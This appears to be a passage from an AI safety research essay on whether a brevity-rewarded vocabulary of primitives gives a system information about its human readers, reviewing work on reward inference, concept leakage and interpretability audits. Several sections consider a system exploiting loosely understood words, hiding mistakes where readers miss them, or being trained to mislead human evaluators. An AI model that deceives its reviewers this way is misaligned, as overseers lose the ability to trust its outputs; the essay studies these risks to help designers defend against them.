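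One could separate the two influences by learning one library from the machine-made boards with the same six primitives, and another from the human boards with less natural primitives. If only the human boards produced humanlike agents, regardless of the primitives, the information would have come from the boards.

The experiment involves no reward for brevity, and 4 × 4 boards are very different from engineering reports. But it suggests that designers can't judge how much information about people a vocabulary contains from only the few terms they chose themselves. They also have to count whatever a compression program added and consider who made the material it compressed.

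### Working back from a design to its maker's aims

Some researchers have built systems that use something a person designed or left behind to infer what that person wanted, though Kumar and colleagues never asked their agents to do this. If such inferences work, a system could treat a primitive set as evidence about its designer's aims.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. The engineer tests it in a few situations and may forget others, so the written reward is only a substitute for what the engineer wants. Their robot treats the written reward as a clue. It assumes that the engineer was likely to write a reward in proportion to

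exp(*β* × true reward earned in the test environment)

where the true reward measures what the engineer really wants and *β* is how competent the robot takes the engineer to be. With *β* = 1, a written reward that earns 2 more units of true reward is about 7.4 times as likely. With *β* = 0, the engineer writes rewards at random and the robot can learn nothing from them.

In the main example, the engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The test maps contain no lava, so the engineer forgets to mention it. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through lava if it later encounters any. A robot that reasons about the engineer notices that any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so it can't tell how bad lava is. Given this uncertainty, a robot that planned cautiously mostly went round the lava.

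The robot still avoided lava in a harder version, in which it received 50 noisy measurements of each patch of ground instead of a label. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three types the engineer knew about. The robot then had to reason from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels. Those labels don't relate to the measurements in a simple way, so it was harder for the robot to infer what the engineer could have meant and how uncertain to be about it.

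The same reasoning applies to a missing primitive. If "resonance" isn't on the list, the designer may think readers find it hard, or may never have considered it. A system could tell these cases apart only if it knew which words the designer had considered. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes the equivalent knowledge about rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the problem as one in which the robot knows the reward the engineer wrote, all the rewards the engineer could have written, and how a robot would behave under each.

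Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A cautious robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Their method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features that the robot can represent. They also assume the engineer makes a simple kind of error and leave systematic bias for later work. A designer of primitive sets who regularly overestimates readers would have this kind of bias. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the engineer's task easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment and treating all the rewards as evidence of one aim. Designers who wrote separate vocabularies for the same readers in several domains would provide similar evidence.

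People also leave evidence of their aims without meaning to. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a room where people have lived is already arranged to suit them. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of the room, people probably took care to walk around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people don't want anyone to walk on the carpet.

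Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that needs only one snapshot of the room. For each set of aims a person might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that would have left the room as the snapshot shows it. It then picks the aims that make the snapshot most likely.

In tests in small grid worlds, the robot learned to avoid vases and a moving toy train. Without being given a task, it inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. It also learned to use up a battery to keep the train running. Robots designed only to avoid making changes did this only when their instructions mentioned the train.

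The robot failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. No sensible person would have gone near it, so the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence of whether they cared about it. The robot did avoid the vase when it didn't know where the person had started and considered every possible starting point. It made other mistakes when it assumed the wrong length of history. If it thought the person had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concluded that they didn't much care for apples.

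These inferences depend on strong assumptions. The robot has an exact model of how its world works, the researchers chose the features it uses, and the person chooses roughly well, making worse mistakes less often. Shah and colleagues add that people don't have to work to satisfy some of their preferences, such as wanting oxygen in the air, so these preferences leave no evidence of effort. Similarly, readers may depend on an ability so universal, such as rereading a sentence, that no designer ever had to choose a primitive with it in mind.

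Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones and trained a network to simulate people's actions backwards in time. From a single snapshot, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill of a simulated body, though the snapshot came from an agent that already performed the skill optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want, and describes how an observer could infer their preferences while they are still discovering good actions. A reader getting used to a new vocabulary is in that position, but this method needs a record of what the person does over time, which a finished list of primitives doesn't provide.

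None of these experiments used a primitive set. They show that an observer can recover a person's aims from something that person made or arranged, if the observer already has a good model of how people make things. In a system without human data, somebody would have to build that model in.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data makes up for the lack of such a model. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and limitations. (This R is unrelated to the R in the information bound.) The person's behaviour in every possible situation is *p*(R). An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both *p* and R from it.

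Suppose a reviewer approves every short proof and rejects every long one. Here are five explanations:

- The reviewer wants correct proofs but can't follow long ones.
- The reviewer wants nothing, and approves short proofs out of habit.
- The reviewer wants exactly this, to approve short proofs and reject long ones, and does so perfectly.
- The reviewer wants to reject short proofs and approve long ones, and always does the opposite of what they want.
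- The reviewer wants incorrect proofs, and has the biases of the first reviewer in reverse.

All five predict the same decision about every proof, so no further observation can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An assistant that acts on its best guess about what a person wants therefore can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

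It doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, which here means the planner and reward function with the shortest description. Given any explanation of the reviewer's behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the reward function to get the behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into the explanation by habit, by perfect success or by perfect failure. These three are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of minus signs, so the explanation in which the reviewer wants incorrect proofs is about as simple as the one in which the reviewer wants correct ones.

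Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the habitual one, because a realistic account of a person has to include details of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted has to include how much the digits distorted each price. People also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about which choices are irrational. Someone who knew everything a person does would still need extra information to settle these questions.

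People nevertheless manage to judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a reasonable choice. Nobody can learn these from behaviour alone. The robots in the vase and lava experiments also depend on such an assumption, because their builders programmed them to treat people as choosing roughly well.

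The proof about simplicity holds only for reasonable languages, those in which those few extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person has a one-digit code and every other explanation is extremely long. A preference for brevity would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language. The language with the one-bit proof works the same way. A choice of primitives can therefore include normative assumptions as well as facts about difficulty.

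At best, the code lengths in an ordinary primitive set record what readers find easy, which is a small part of how they behave. A safety inspector may find a two-page report easier than a forty-page one and still want the longer report because it lists every way the bridge could fail. Nobody could infer that preference from the code lengths, or even from 100,000 records of which reports the inspector approved, since approving mostly short reports could reflect what the inspector wanted or how tired they were.

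The result limits what a system can learn about readers' real interests, but it doesn't protect readers from manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that can already predict everything a person does. An optimiser needs only those predictions to win the reviewer's approval, and all five explanations yield the same predictions.

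## Whether an optimiser can exploit a fixed primitive set

An optimiser is any process that searches for outputs that score well on some measure, whether or not it models people. A primitive set predicts much less about readers than a model of their approval does, and there is a good case that it gives an optimiser nothing to exploit.

### The case that the set is inert

The designer fixes the primitive set before training starts, and the lengths it assigns don't depend on who reads the output or how badly they misread it. A system also can't query the set about readers. Suppose a system has written a thousand versions of a misleading argument. With a learned reader model, it could predict how readers would judge each version and keep the most convincing. The primitive set would give it only a thousand lengths, all calculated from the few dozen bits that the designer put into the set.

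The reward also gives the system no reason to mislead anyone, because the score for a correct, short output doesn't depend on whether people read or accept it.

This shows that the system gets no feedback from readers, but an optimiser can exploit a measure without feedback. If the shortest correct output is one that people misread, a search for the shortest output will find it. The argument also assumes that the system knows nothing else about people. A system might work out readers' habits from the list, or recognise its readers in the list because it has learned about people elsewhere.

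### The tallest mast

In the wudsy experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues stopped participants after 5, 10 and 25 sets and asked them to write what the word meant. Some participants took it to mean the unique tallest object and others took it to mean any object as tall as the tallest, but people in both groups wrote "tallest".

Ties were common in that experiment. The experimenters drew objects at random from 27 possibilities, nine of each size, so at least two objects in a set of five tie for tallest about 64% of the time. Some participants may have learned the wrong one of the two rules, and the experiment shows only how people write, so it doesn't test how they read. But if writers use one word for both rules, a reader can hardly tell from the word which rule the writer meant.

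Suppose a designer makes *tallest* a primitive in a language for airfield safety, and defines it as "no other mast is taller". The language has 64 symbols of 6 bits each. A system has to report which masts need a warning light, and it can describe such a mast, *x*, in two ways:

*tallest x*

*not exists y taller y x*

The longer expression means "there is no *y* such that *y* is taller than *x*". Both expressions are correct, but the shorter one earns a higher reward because it takes 12 bits rather than 36. If two masts tie for tallest at 80 metres, both need lights. A reader who thinks that only one mast can be the tallest will fit one light. A careful reader would have been more likely to notice that both masts qualify if given the longer expression.

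Brevity can also change which rule the system reports. A rule that applies only to a mast taller than all the others takes eight symbols, or 48 bits:

*all y implies tallest y same y x*

This means "any mast that is tallest is *x*". If the test data contain no ties, this rule and *tallest x* fit every case equally well, so the one that is 36 bits shorter gets the higher reward. This would be true even if the regulation concerned only a mast taller than all the others.

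A system can exploit a fixed primitive set without knowing what readers think. Everyday words are often loose, so a designer who gives them short codes because readers know them also makes loose wording short. Searching harder makes the problem worse. Suppose a system can choose from 1,000 correct outputs, and 100 of them save 24 bits by using a word that readers understand loosely. If lengths otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 bits, the shortest output uses such a word about 56% of the time, compared with 10% for an output picked at random.

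However, this search is just as likely to use *tallest* where the misreading makes a sound design look dangerous, because it doesn't aim at misreadings. A system that could predict its readers' misreadings could keep only those that work in its favour. A designer who notices the problem can also fix it, for instance by replacing *tallest* with one primitive for a sole tallest object and another for a joint tallest one.

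### Short, understood and believed

Researchers who build interpretable models often share the assumption behind the brevity reward. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), for example, treats shorter sets of if-then rules as generally more interpretable, and measures a set's complexity by the total number of conditions in its rules. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people were most accurate when an explanation contained at most 8 concepts, and the most common preference was for fewer than 16.

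A description can be short and use only familiar words, yet still be hard to follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) repeats an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver has to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. That rule might describe a long journey in one sentence, but few drivers would want to follow it.

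Fürnkranz and his co-authors distinguish a rule's comprehensibility from its plausibility. One rule is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. To test whether length affects plausibility, they showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases.

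Their mushroom data show how different such rules can look. A program that favours short rules found the rule that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, which covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A version that favours longer rules found one with five conditions, including a white veil and a silky stalk, which covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

The workers made 1,002 judgements about 158 pairs. The correlations in the table can range from −1 to 1, and a positive one means that people found longer rules more plausible.

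| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Correlation between length and plausibility | Correlation after a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

People significantly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, but showed no significant preference either way in the other two subjects.

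The last column concerns a possible misunderstanding of *and*. Most people expect an invitation to "friends and colleagues" to include anyone who is either, whereas a formal *and* covers only people who are both. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with extra quiz questions, in which one of the rules combined mutually exclusive conditions and so could never apply. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms.

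Some workers may have failed the quiz through carelessness, but the result is still awkward for designers, because *and* is an obvious choice for a short primitive and the wudsy participants learned it easily. People can apparently learn an idea from examples and still misread the word for it in a written rule.

The preference for longer rules is less of a problem, because a system rewarded for brevity has no incentive to pad its rules, even if padding would convince people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

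A preference for short rules may also lead readers towards better evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues told one group of workers how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. The workers' preferences followed the success rate but not the number of films. In one pair, a rule was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and a longer rule was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, that extra percentage point means nothing, and a reader who preferred the shorter rule would choose the one with more data behind it.

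Shortening a rule can also remove information readers need. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) simplifies a formula for predicting credit defaults in several ways. In its worked example, a scorecard gives an applicant 5 points for using a lot of their available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for being young, and flags anyone with at least 6. A simpler tally flags anyone who meets at least two of these conditions. A young applicant in a new job who uses little credit scores 4 points, so only the tally flags them. If both versions do well enough on the test data, a reward for brevity favours the tally, and its readers can't see that high credit use counted five times as much as being young.

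Adding up symbols also ignores how the parts of an output interact. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) argues that a collection of rules can be hard to follow even when each rule is easy. Several rules may apply to one case and push in opposite directions, so a reviewer has to combine them all to reconstruct the prediction. A brevity reward would score this collection the same as one of equal length whose rules apply one at a time. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a user study of two kinds of explanation, the explanation's complexity had no significant effect on the results. Rules helped people while they could see them, but were harder to recall.

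Readers who misunderstand a short output may still be confident that they understand it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers even when the answers were wrong. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in confidence between people who saw explanations and people who didn't. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether shorter explanations would have helped.

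### Familiar names for other information

A system can also use a primitive with a familiar name to carry information that the name doesn't suggest. This can happen when the primitive has no written definition and a neural network decides where it applies. For example, a designer might include a primitive *corroded* and train a network to recognise corrosion in photographs of bridges.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of arrangement with pictures of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every picture of a 4 or a 5, then trained a network to give each remaining picture two scores, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". They trained a second network to predict from these two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. Since no picture showed a 4 or a 5, the scores should have been useless and the second network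 should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The scores still varied with the general appearance of each picture, and the second network could use this variation. Someone who read that the system had relied on "is a 4" would misunderstand how it worked.

A missing concept makes this worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true. Each fact was true half the time, and the system had named concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the system has to guess, so it should be right 75% of the time overall. When the researchers trained both parts of the system together, it was right more than 90% of the time, because the scores for the two named facts also carried information about the third.

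One possible remedy is to replace scores with yes-or-no values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such values can't leak by definition if the system learns the concepts separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found, however, that even 100 meaningless, randomly generated yes-or-no concepts let a network tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, compared with 92% when it could use scores. Both claims can be true, because an accurate yes-or-no value adds nothing to its own concept, but many values combined can still reveal a lot that nobody would guess from the names.

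Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having, since real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model restricted to 22 named concepts identified birds correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed channels did so 73.3% of the time. With suitable training, the second model also used the named concepts much as the first did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most important items for each species. Both models' explanations were still incomplete.

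In all these experiments the extra information is about the pictures or the task, so it doesn't help a system learn about readers. It arises because training rewards accuracy, and a named score can easily store whatever improves accuracy. A language whose primitives have written definitions avoids most of the problem, because a checker can confirm that each word applies exactly where its definition holds. If the list of primitives is incomplete, the system has to write a longer description instead of stretching a word's meaning.

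### Working out readers' habits from the list

A system that has never seen human writing but has the list of primitives could try to infer what readers find hard, then put a mistake where they are likely to miss it. It would have to know that somebody will read its output, that short codes mark words the designer thought easy and not just common words, and which other words the designer could have chosen. It would also need to know how people respond to difficulty, since a reader who finds a passage hard might skim it, but might also check it twice or ask a colleague.

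The lengths leave out much of the information such a system would need. "Blue or green", "circle or blue" and "circle and blue" all take three symbols, but participants in the wudsy experiment seemed to find "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", perhaps because it concerns only colour. They also did better on "circle and blue" than on "circle or blue". A system with no answers from people could not find out where the list is wrong.

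The system would also need a reason to use what it had inferred. If the automatic check catches every mistake, the system gains nothing by hiding one. If the check covers only part of the task, such as the strength of a bridge but not its maintenance, a system rewarded for brevity is rewarded for leaving out a maintenance warning, and it doesn't need to infer whether readers would notice. For a system that designers have kept away from people, inferring readers' habits from the list is therefore a much more remote danger than leaving things out.

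### Systems that have already read about people

Most current language models already have the knowledge that the isolated system lacks. Developers train them to predict text that people wrote, and predicting an engineer's next sentence well involves learning something about how engineers argue. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment seems much less likely to develop models of people than one that learns from human text and video. If a developer later trains a language model to write short proofs in a fixed vocabulary, the model may well keep what it learned earlier.

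Such a model can use the list to identify readers it has already learned about, which takes only a few bits. It might then adapt its output to them. Lumadjeng and colleagues compared people who work in finance and risk with AI researchers, and found that preferences among different forms of a credit model varied with professional background. A system that recognised lenders from words such as "collateral" and "arrears" could choose the form that lenders prefer. That would help lenders if it only made the output easier to follow, but not if they tend to miss certain faults in that form.

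The system learns more about its audience from the list when it has fewer other clues. If the instructions mention bridge inspectors, the list adds little. It matters most when designers have removed every other sign of the audience and believe they have hidden it. Experiments would be needed to show whether a language model would use a list in this way. Researchers could give the same model two lists written for different readers, set it the same problems, and look for differences in its arguments that the vocabulary alone doesn't explain.

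Designers can avoid this danger by keeping human writing out of training, as the original proposal intends, but that rules out most current language models. A theorem prover that learns only from formal proofs written by people is an intermediate case, because the choice of names, comments and lemmas carries some information about the writers.

### Revising the list after bad output

Designers are unlikely to get the list of primitives right at the first attempt. If readers misunderstand *tallest*, the designers will probably change its code, retrain the system and show readers the new output. The list is fixed during each training run, but designers revise it over the whole project in response to what readers misunderstand.

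Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish in-loop optimisation, in which the system itself searches for outputs that satisfy a model of human judgement, from outer-loop optimisation, in which engineers inspect an output, reject it and debug the system that produced it. Both favour outputs that wrongly pass inspection, but they consider the outer loop weaker because the system encounters it less often.

A rough calculation supports them. Picking one of a million candidates conveys up to 20 bits about the standard used to choose, and a training process can repeat such choices many times. Engineers who pick one of ten versions convey at most 3.3 bits.

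Rewriting the list can convey more information than a simple rejection. One choice of 10 primitives from 100 conveys up to 44 bits, so ten fresh choices convey up to 440. If the designers instead replace one primitive per round, they have 10 to drop and 90 to add. That makes 900 possibilities, or up to 9.8 bits per round and 98 bits over ten rounds.

These totals cover the whole series of lists. If the designers train a new system from scratch each time and give it only the latest list, that list still carries at most 44 bits. The system can use the earlier lists only if some of their information survives, for instance because the designers keep training the same network. The limit on each list stays the same, but the first list reflects what the designers thought readers would find simple, while the tenth also reflects which outputs got past the reviewers.

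An output can pass because the reviewers missed its faults. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of bad designs, and the system can't produce a good one. A single review lets a bad design through 10% of the time. If the designers revise the list and try again after each rejection, up to ten times in all, the chance that a bad design gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This treats the rounds as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Designers fix only the words that caused misreadings they noticed, so the misreadings that remain are increasingly the kind that reviewers miss. For example, *tallest* will survive every revision if no reviewed output has two masts of equal height.

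If designers never revise the list, it will keep even the words that everyone knows are misleading. They could instead revise it based on people's answers to separate comprehension questions with known answers, and ignore whether reviewers liked the system's latest design. The revisions would still add information about readers to the list, but they would select for words that people understand.

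### What a learned reader model would add

A learned reader model can predict the readers' judgement of every candidate during training, so a training run could select for predicted approval a million times before an engineer sees any output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

The same researchers also tried rewarding a model only for correct answers. It was right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question-answering tasks, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators said they were unsure. A system rewarded for correctness and brevity resembles this model more than the one trained on approval. It would typically fail by puzzling readers, which is safer than wrongly convincing them, provided that puzzled readers don't approve the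 output anyway.

One clear advantage of a learned model is that it can correct mistakes that a list would repeat. With the right data, it could learn that people misread *tallest* when there are ties, or that four uses of *not* are harder to understand in one sentence than spread across four. Designers could fit it to people's answers to comprehension questions instead of their approval, which would give the system less direct help with persuasion. But if the model accurately predicts which sentences people will misread, an optimiser could use it to find those sentences.

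## What an audit of a primitive set can and cannot establish

A learned reader model may predict readers better than a list of primitives does, but nobody can check a large model by reading it. An auditor can read a short list before training starts, checking what each word means and the penalty for using it, and may catch some of the designer's mistakes about readers.

### Auditing the red-and-square language

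The auditor begins by reading the name and definition of every primitive. Definitions matter because a designer can shorten expressions by moving content into the primitives. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024) compares three ways of defining the basic statements from which a program builds rules about data. The rules got shorter as the statements became more expressive. The paper treats short rules as easy to interpret, but a reader who has to unpack each statement may have just as much to understand.

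The auditor then works out which ideas count as simple under the set. In the language of red and square, there are four kinds of object: red squares, other red things, other squares, and everything else. An idea can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ideas, few enough for the auditor to find the shortest expression for each by hand.

| Idea | Symbols with *and, or, not* | Symbols with *xor* added |
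|---|---|---|
| "Red"; "square" | 1 | 1 |
| "Not red"; "not square" | 2 | 2 |
| "Both"; "red or square" | 3 | 3 |
| "Not both"; "neither"; "red but not square"; "square but not red"; "red or not square"; "square or not red" | 4 | 4 |
| Every object | 4 | 4 |
| No object | 4 | 3 |
| "Exactly one" | 8 | 3 |
| "Both or neither" | 8 | 4 |

The next step is a comparison with what readers understand. This requires a test, because people can call a description simple and still misread it. *Rules or Weights?* uses two suitable tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts a system's output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one attribute of the case so that the output changes. For the toy language, readers could read a description and pick out the objects it covers. If they made many more mistakes with "exactly one" than with "red or square", the second column of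 lengths would not match how hard the descriptions are for them to understand.

The auditor also changes the list to see how the codes change. Adding *xor* reduces the number of symbols for only three of the 16 ideas and makes the codes for the other 13 about 11% longer. Software can help with this step for mathematical formulas. *rEGGression* (2025) describes a tool that lists the formulas a search has visited, filters them by size, and counts how often a given building block appears.

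Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison with readers unlike the designers, because a list that engineers wrote and tested on other engineers might not suit a city council.

### From 16 ideas to 4.3 billion

With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of object, so the number of ideas is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for three features, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five. Each extra feature adds only one word to the list. Anyone can read the eight words of the five-feature language (*and*, *or*, *not* and the features) in a few seconds, but testing a reader on every idea it can express, at a minute each, would take about 8,200 years.

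Swapping "red" and "square" throughout an expression doesn't change its length, so an auditor could count ideas that differ only by such swaps as one, which would reduce the 4.3 billion ideas to about 37 million. A reader would still need 71 years to get through them, and grouping ideas this way assumes that readers find all the features equally familiar. Adding a sixth feature raises the original count to about 18 billion billion.

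Most of these ideas have long descriptions that a reward for brevity would seldom select, so the auditor can start with the shortest expressions. The five-feature language has only 1,525 expressions of up to five symbols, many of them equivalent. With 40 features, there are 544,200 such expressions, and a report on a bridge could easily run to hundreds of symbols.

Auditors can also test a random sample of outputs. If readers correctly understand all 300 outputs in a sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that people misread fewer than 1% of the outputs from which it was drawn. But a system that searches for the shortest output may produce the misread ones more often than random sampling would, because loose words like *tallest* save symbols. The auditor should therefore sample what the trained system produces, and take a new sample if training continues.

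### Costs set by hand and costs fitted to answers

Symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, provides a way to test whether people can audit a primitive set because people wrote it.

One such program is PySR. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, every operator, constant and variable has a complexity of 1 by default, and a formula's complexity is the sum of these values. Users can change the values. They can also restrict what an operator applies to, for example by allowing only a single constant or variable as an exponent. The developer recommends this restriction from experience because it leads to more interpretable equations, so it is a clear example of a designer's belief about readers.

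Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) based the measure of interpretability in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* on a survey. They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked each respondent eight multiple-choice questions. Half were about a formula's output and half about its behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds as one variable changes. Respondents also rated their confidence. In total, 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

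The researchers grouped formulas of similar make-up and scored each group by multiplying the share of correct answers by the average confidence. They then fitted a simple equation to the 73 groups that had enough answers:

readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*s* − 4.5*c*

Here *ℓ* is the number of symbols, and *o* is the number of operations. *s* is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and *c* is the number of times one of these applies directly to another.

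Virgolin and colleagues fitted this equation to people's answers, so it is a learned reader model. Adding up its deductions for each kind of symbol also gives a table of penalties much like PySR's.

| Part of a formula | PySR's default cost | Deduction in the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 | 0.2 |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sine, cosine, root or power | 1 | 4.1 |
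| Extra when one of these applies directly to another | 0 | 4.5 |

The two tables can rank two formulas differently by complexity. PySR's default gives sin(cos *x*) a complexity of 3 and *xy* + *z* a complexity of 5, but the fitted equation deducts 12.9 points for sin(cos *x*) and only 2 for *xy* + *z*. An auditor can work out by hand how much PySR's values would have to change to reverse its ranking. If sine and cosine each had a complexity of 2, the formulas would tie, and if each had a complexity of 3, sin(cos *x*) would be more complex.

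So the fitted table is as easy to read as the handmade one, and there is evidence that it predicts the scores. It explained 54.5% of the variance in scores for groups of formulas left out of the fitting. By the same rough conversion as for Feldman's measure, it would put about three pairs in four in the right order.

An auditor can also find a weakness in how Virgolin and colleagues defined readability. Suppose 60% of people answer correctly about one formula, with an average confidence of 90%, while 80% answer correctly about another, with an average confidence of 60%. Multiplying these figures gives scores of 54% and 48%, so the formula that more people get wrong counts as more readable. Confident mistakes are the worst kind for a safety inspector. This weakness isn't visible in the four coefficients, so the auditor can find it only because the researchers published how they calculated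 the score.

Some fitted models are harder to read. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) describes a system that repeatedly has a user choose the more interpretable of two formulas and, during the search, trains a neural network on those choices to estimate interpretability. An auditor can't simply read off what the network has learned.

In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024), Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues tried a more general version on 42 students. In a blind comparison, the students on average preferred formulas from searches that used plain length or Virgolin's equation over formulas the system had tailored to them. They had given only about 50 answers per search, and the network's predictions of their choices were often wrong. With so few answers, the network was less useful than length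 or the equation, as well as harder to audit. Users of the original system had answered about 100 times and tended to prefer the tailored formulas.

### Rated simple, and understood

Testing readers is the part of an audit that recent research most often leaves out. *GESR* (2026) measures how interpretable a formula is by counting its nodes, or symbols. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas with more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may strain readers. An auditor could use such a figure as a first guess, but would still have to test it on the readers in question.

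Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 people, showing them an equation for predicting loan defaults or fraud and three simplified forms of it: a scorecard, a tally, and a "directional" rule that specifies only whether each factor should be high or low. Respondents rated all three simplified forms as easier than the equation. Yet for every form, between 92% and 100% of answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct. This comprehension question hardly distinguished the forms, perhaps because it was too easy. Someone can know that low payments raise the predicted risk without being able to work out which applicants the rule will flag.

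In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict what a model would do, using explanations that showed how much each input mattered. Only some of them became good at it, even when the explanations were completely correct. Moderately wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, but making the explanations worse than that changed little further. The study is only indirect evidence about brevity, because importance scores are not expressions in a vocabulary, but it does show that an auditor can't infer that people understand a model just because its explanations are correct.

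Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, warn that even fairly small formulas can be hard to understand for experts without a strong mathematical background. They had one language model explain PySR's formulas in words and another reconstruct each formula from the explanation. An explanation passed if both formulas gave nearly the same results on 200 test inputs, which happened in 84% of 250 runs. They left tests on human readers for later. A successful reconstruction shows that the information is in the text, but a person may still fail to understand it.

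One of their test cases also shows that a readability audit would miss the absence of meaningful structure. PySR described some artificial data with the product of two variables, a three-symbol formula that explains 99.7% of the variance. The true formula has four variables, a square root and a fraction. Readers would easily understand the short formula, but as Mayrhuber and colleagues point out, it leaves out structure that an expert would find meaningful.

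### A library too large to read

Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof-checking language Lean, is a vocabulary that people wrote. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 588 contributors. In February 2026, the mathematician Johan Commelin reported in *O(1000) definitions for Annals* that the library had 124,201 definitions by the project's own count. An auditor who spent one minute on each would need about a full working year, and more definitions would be added in that time. The complete library, as exported for proof checkers, is 112.1 million lines long, according to the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

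Reading the definitions wouldn't be enough either. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped the dependencies among 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries, and found 8.4 million. Lean adds 74.2% of these automatically, so they don't appear in the text that people wrote. Even for the statement that *a* + 0 = *a*, Lean brings in entries that specify what "+" and "0" mean for this kind of number.

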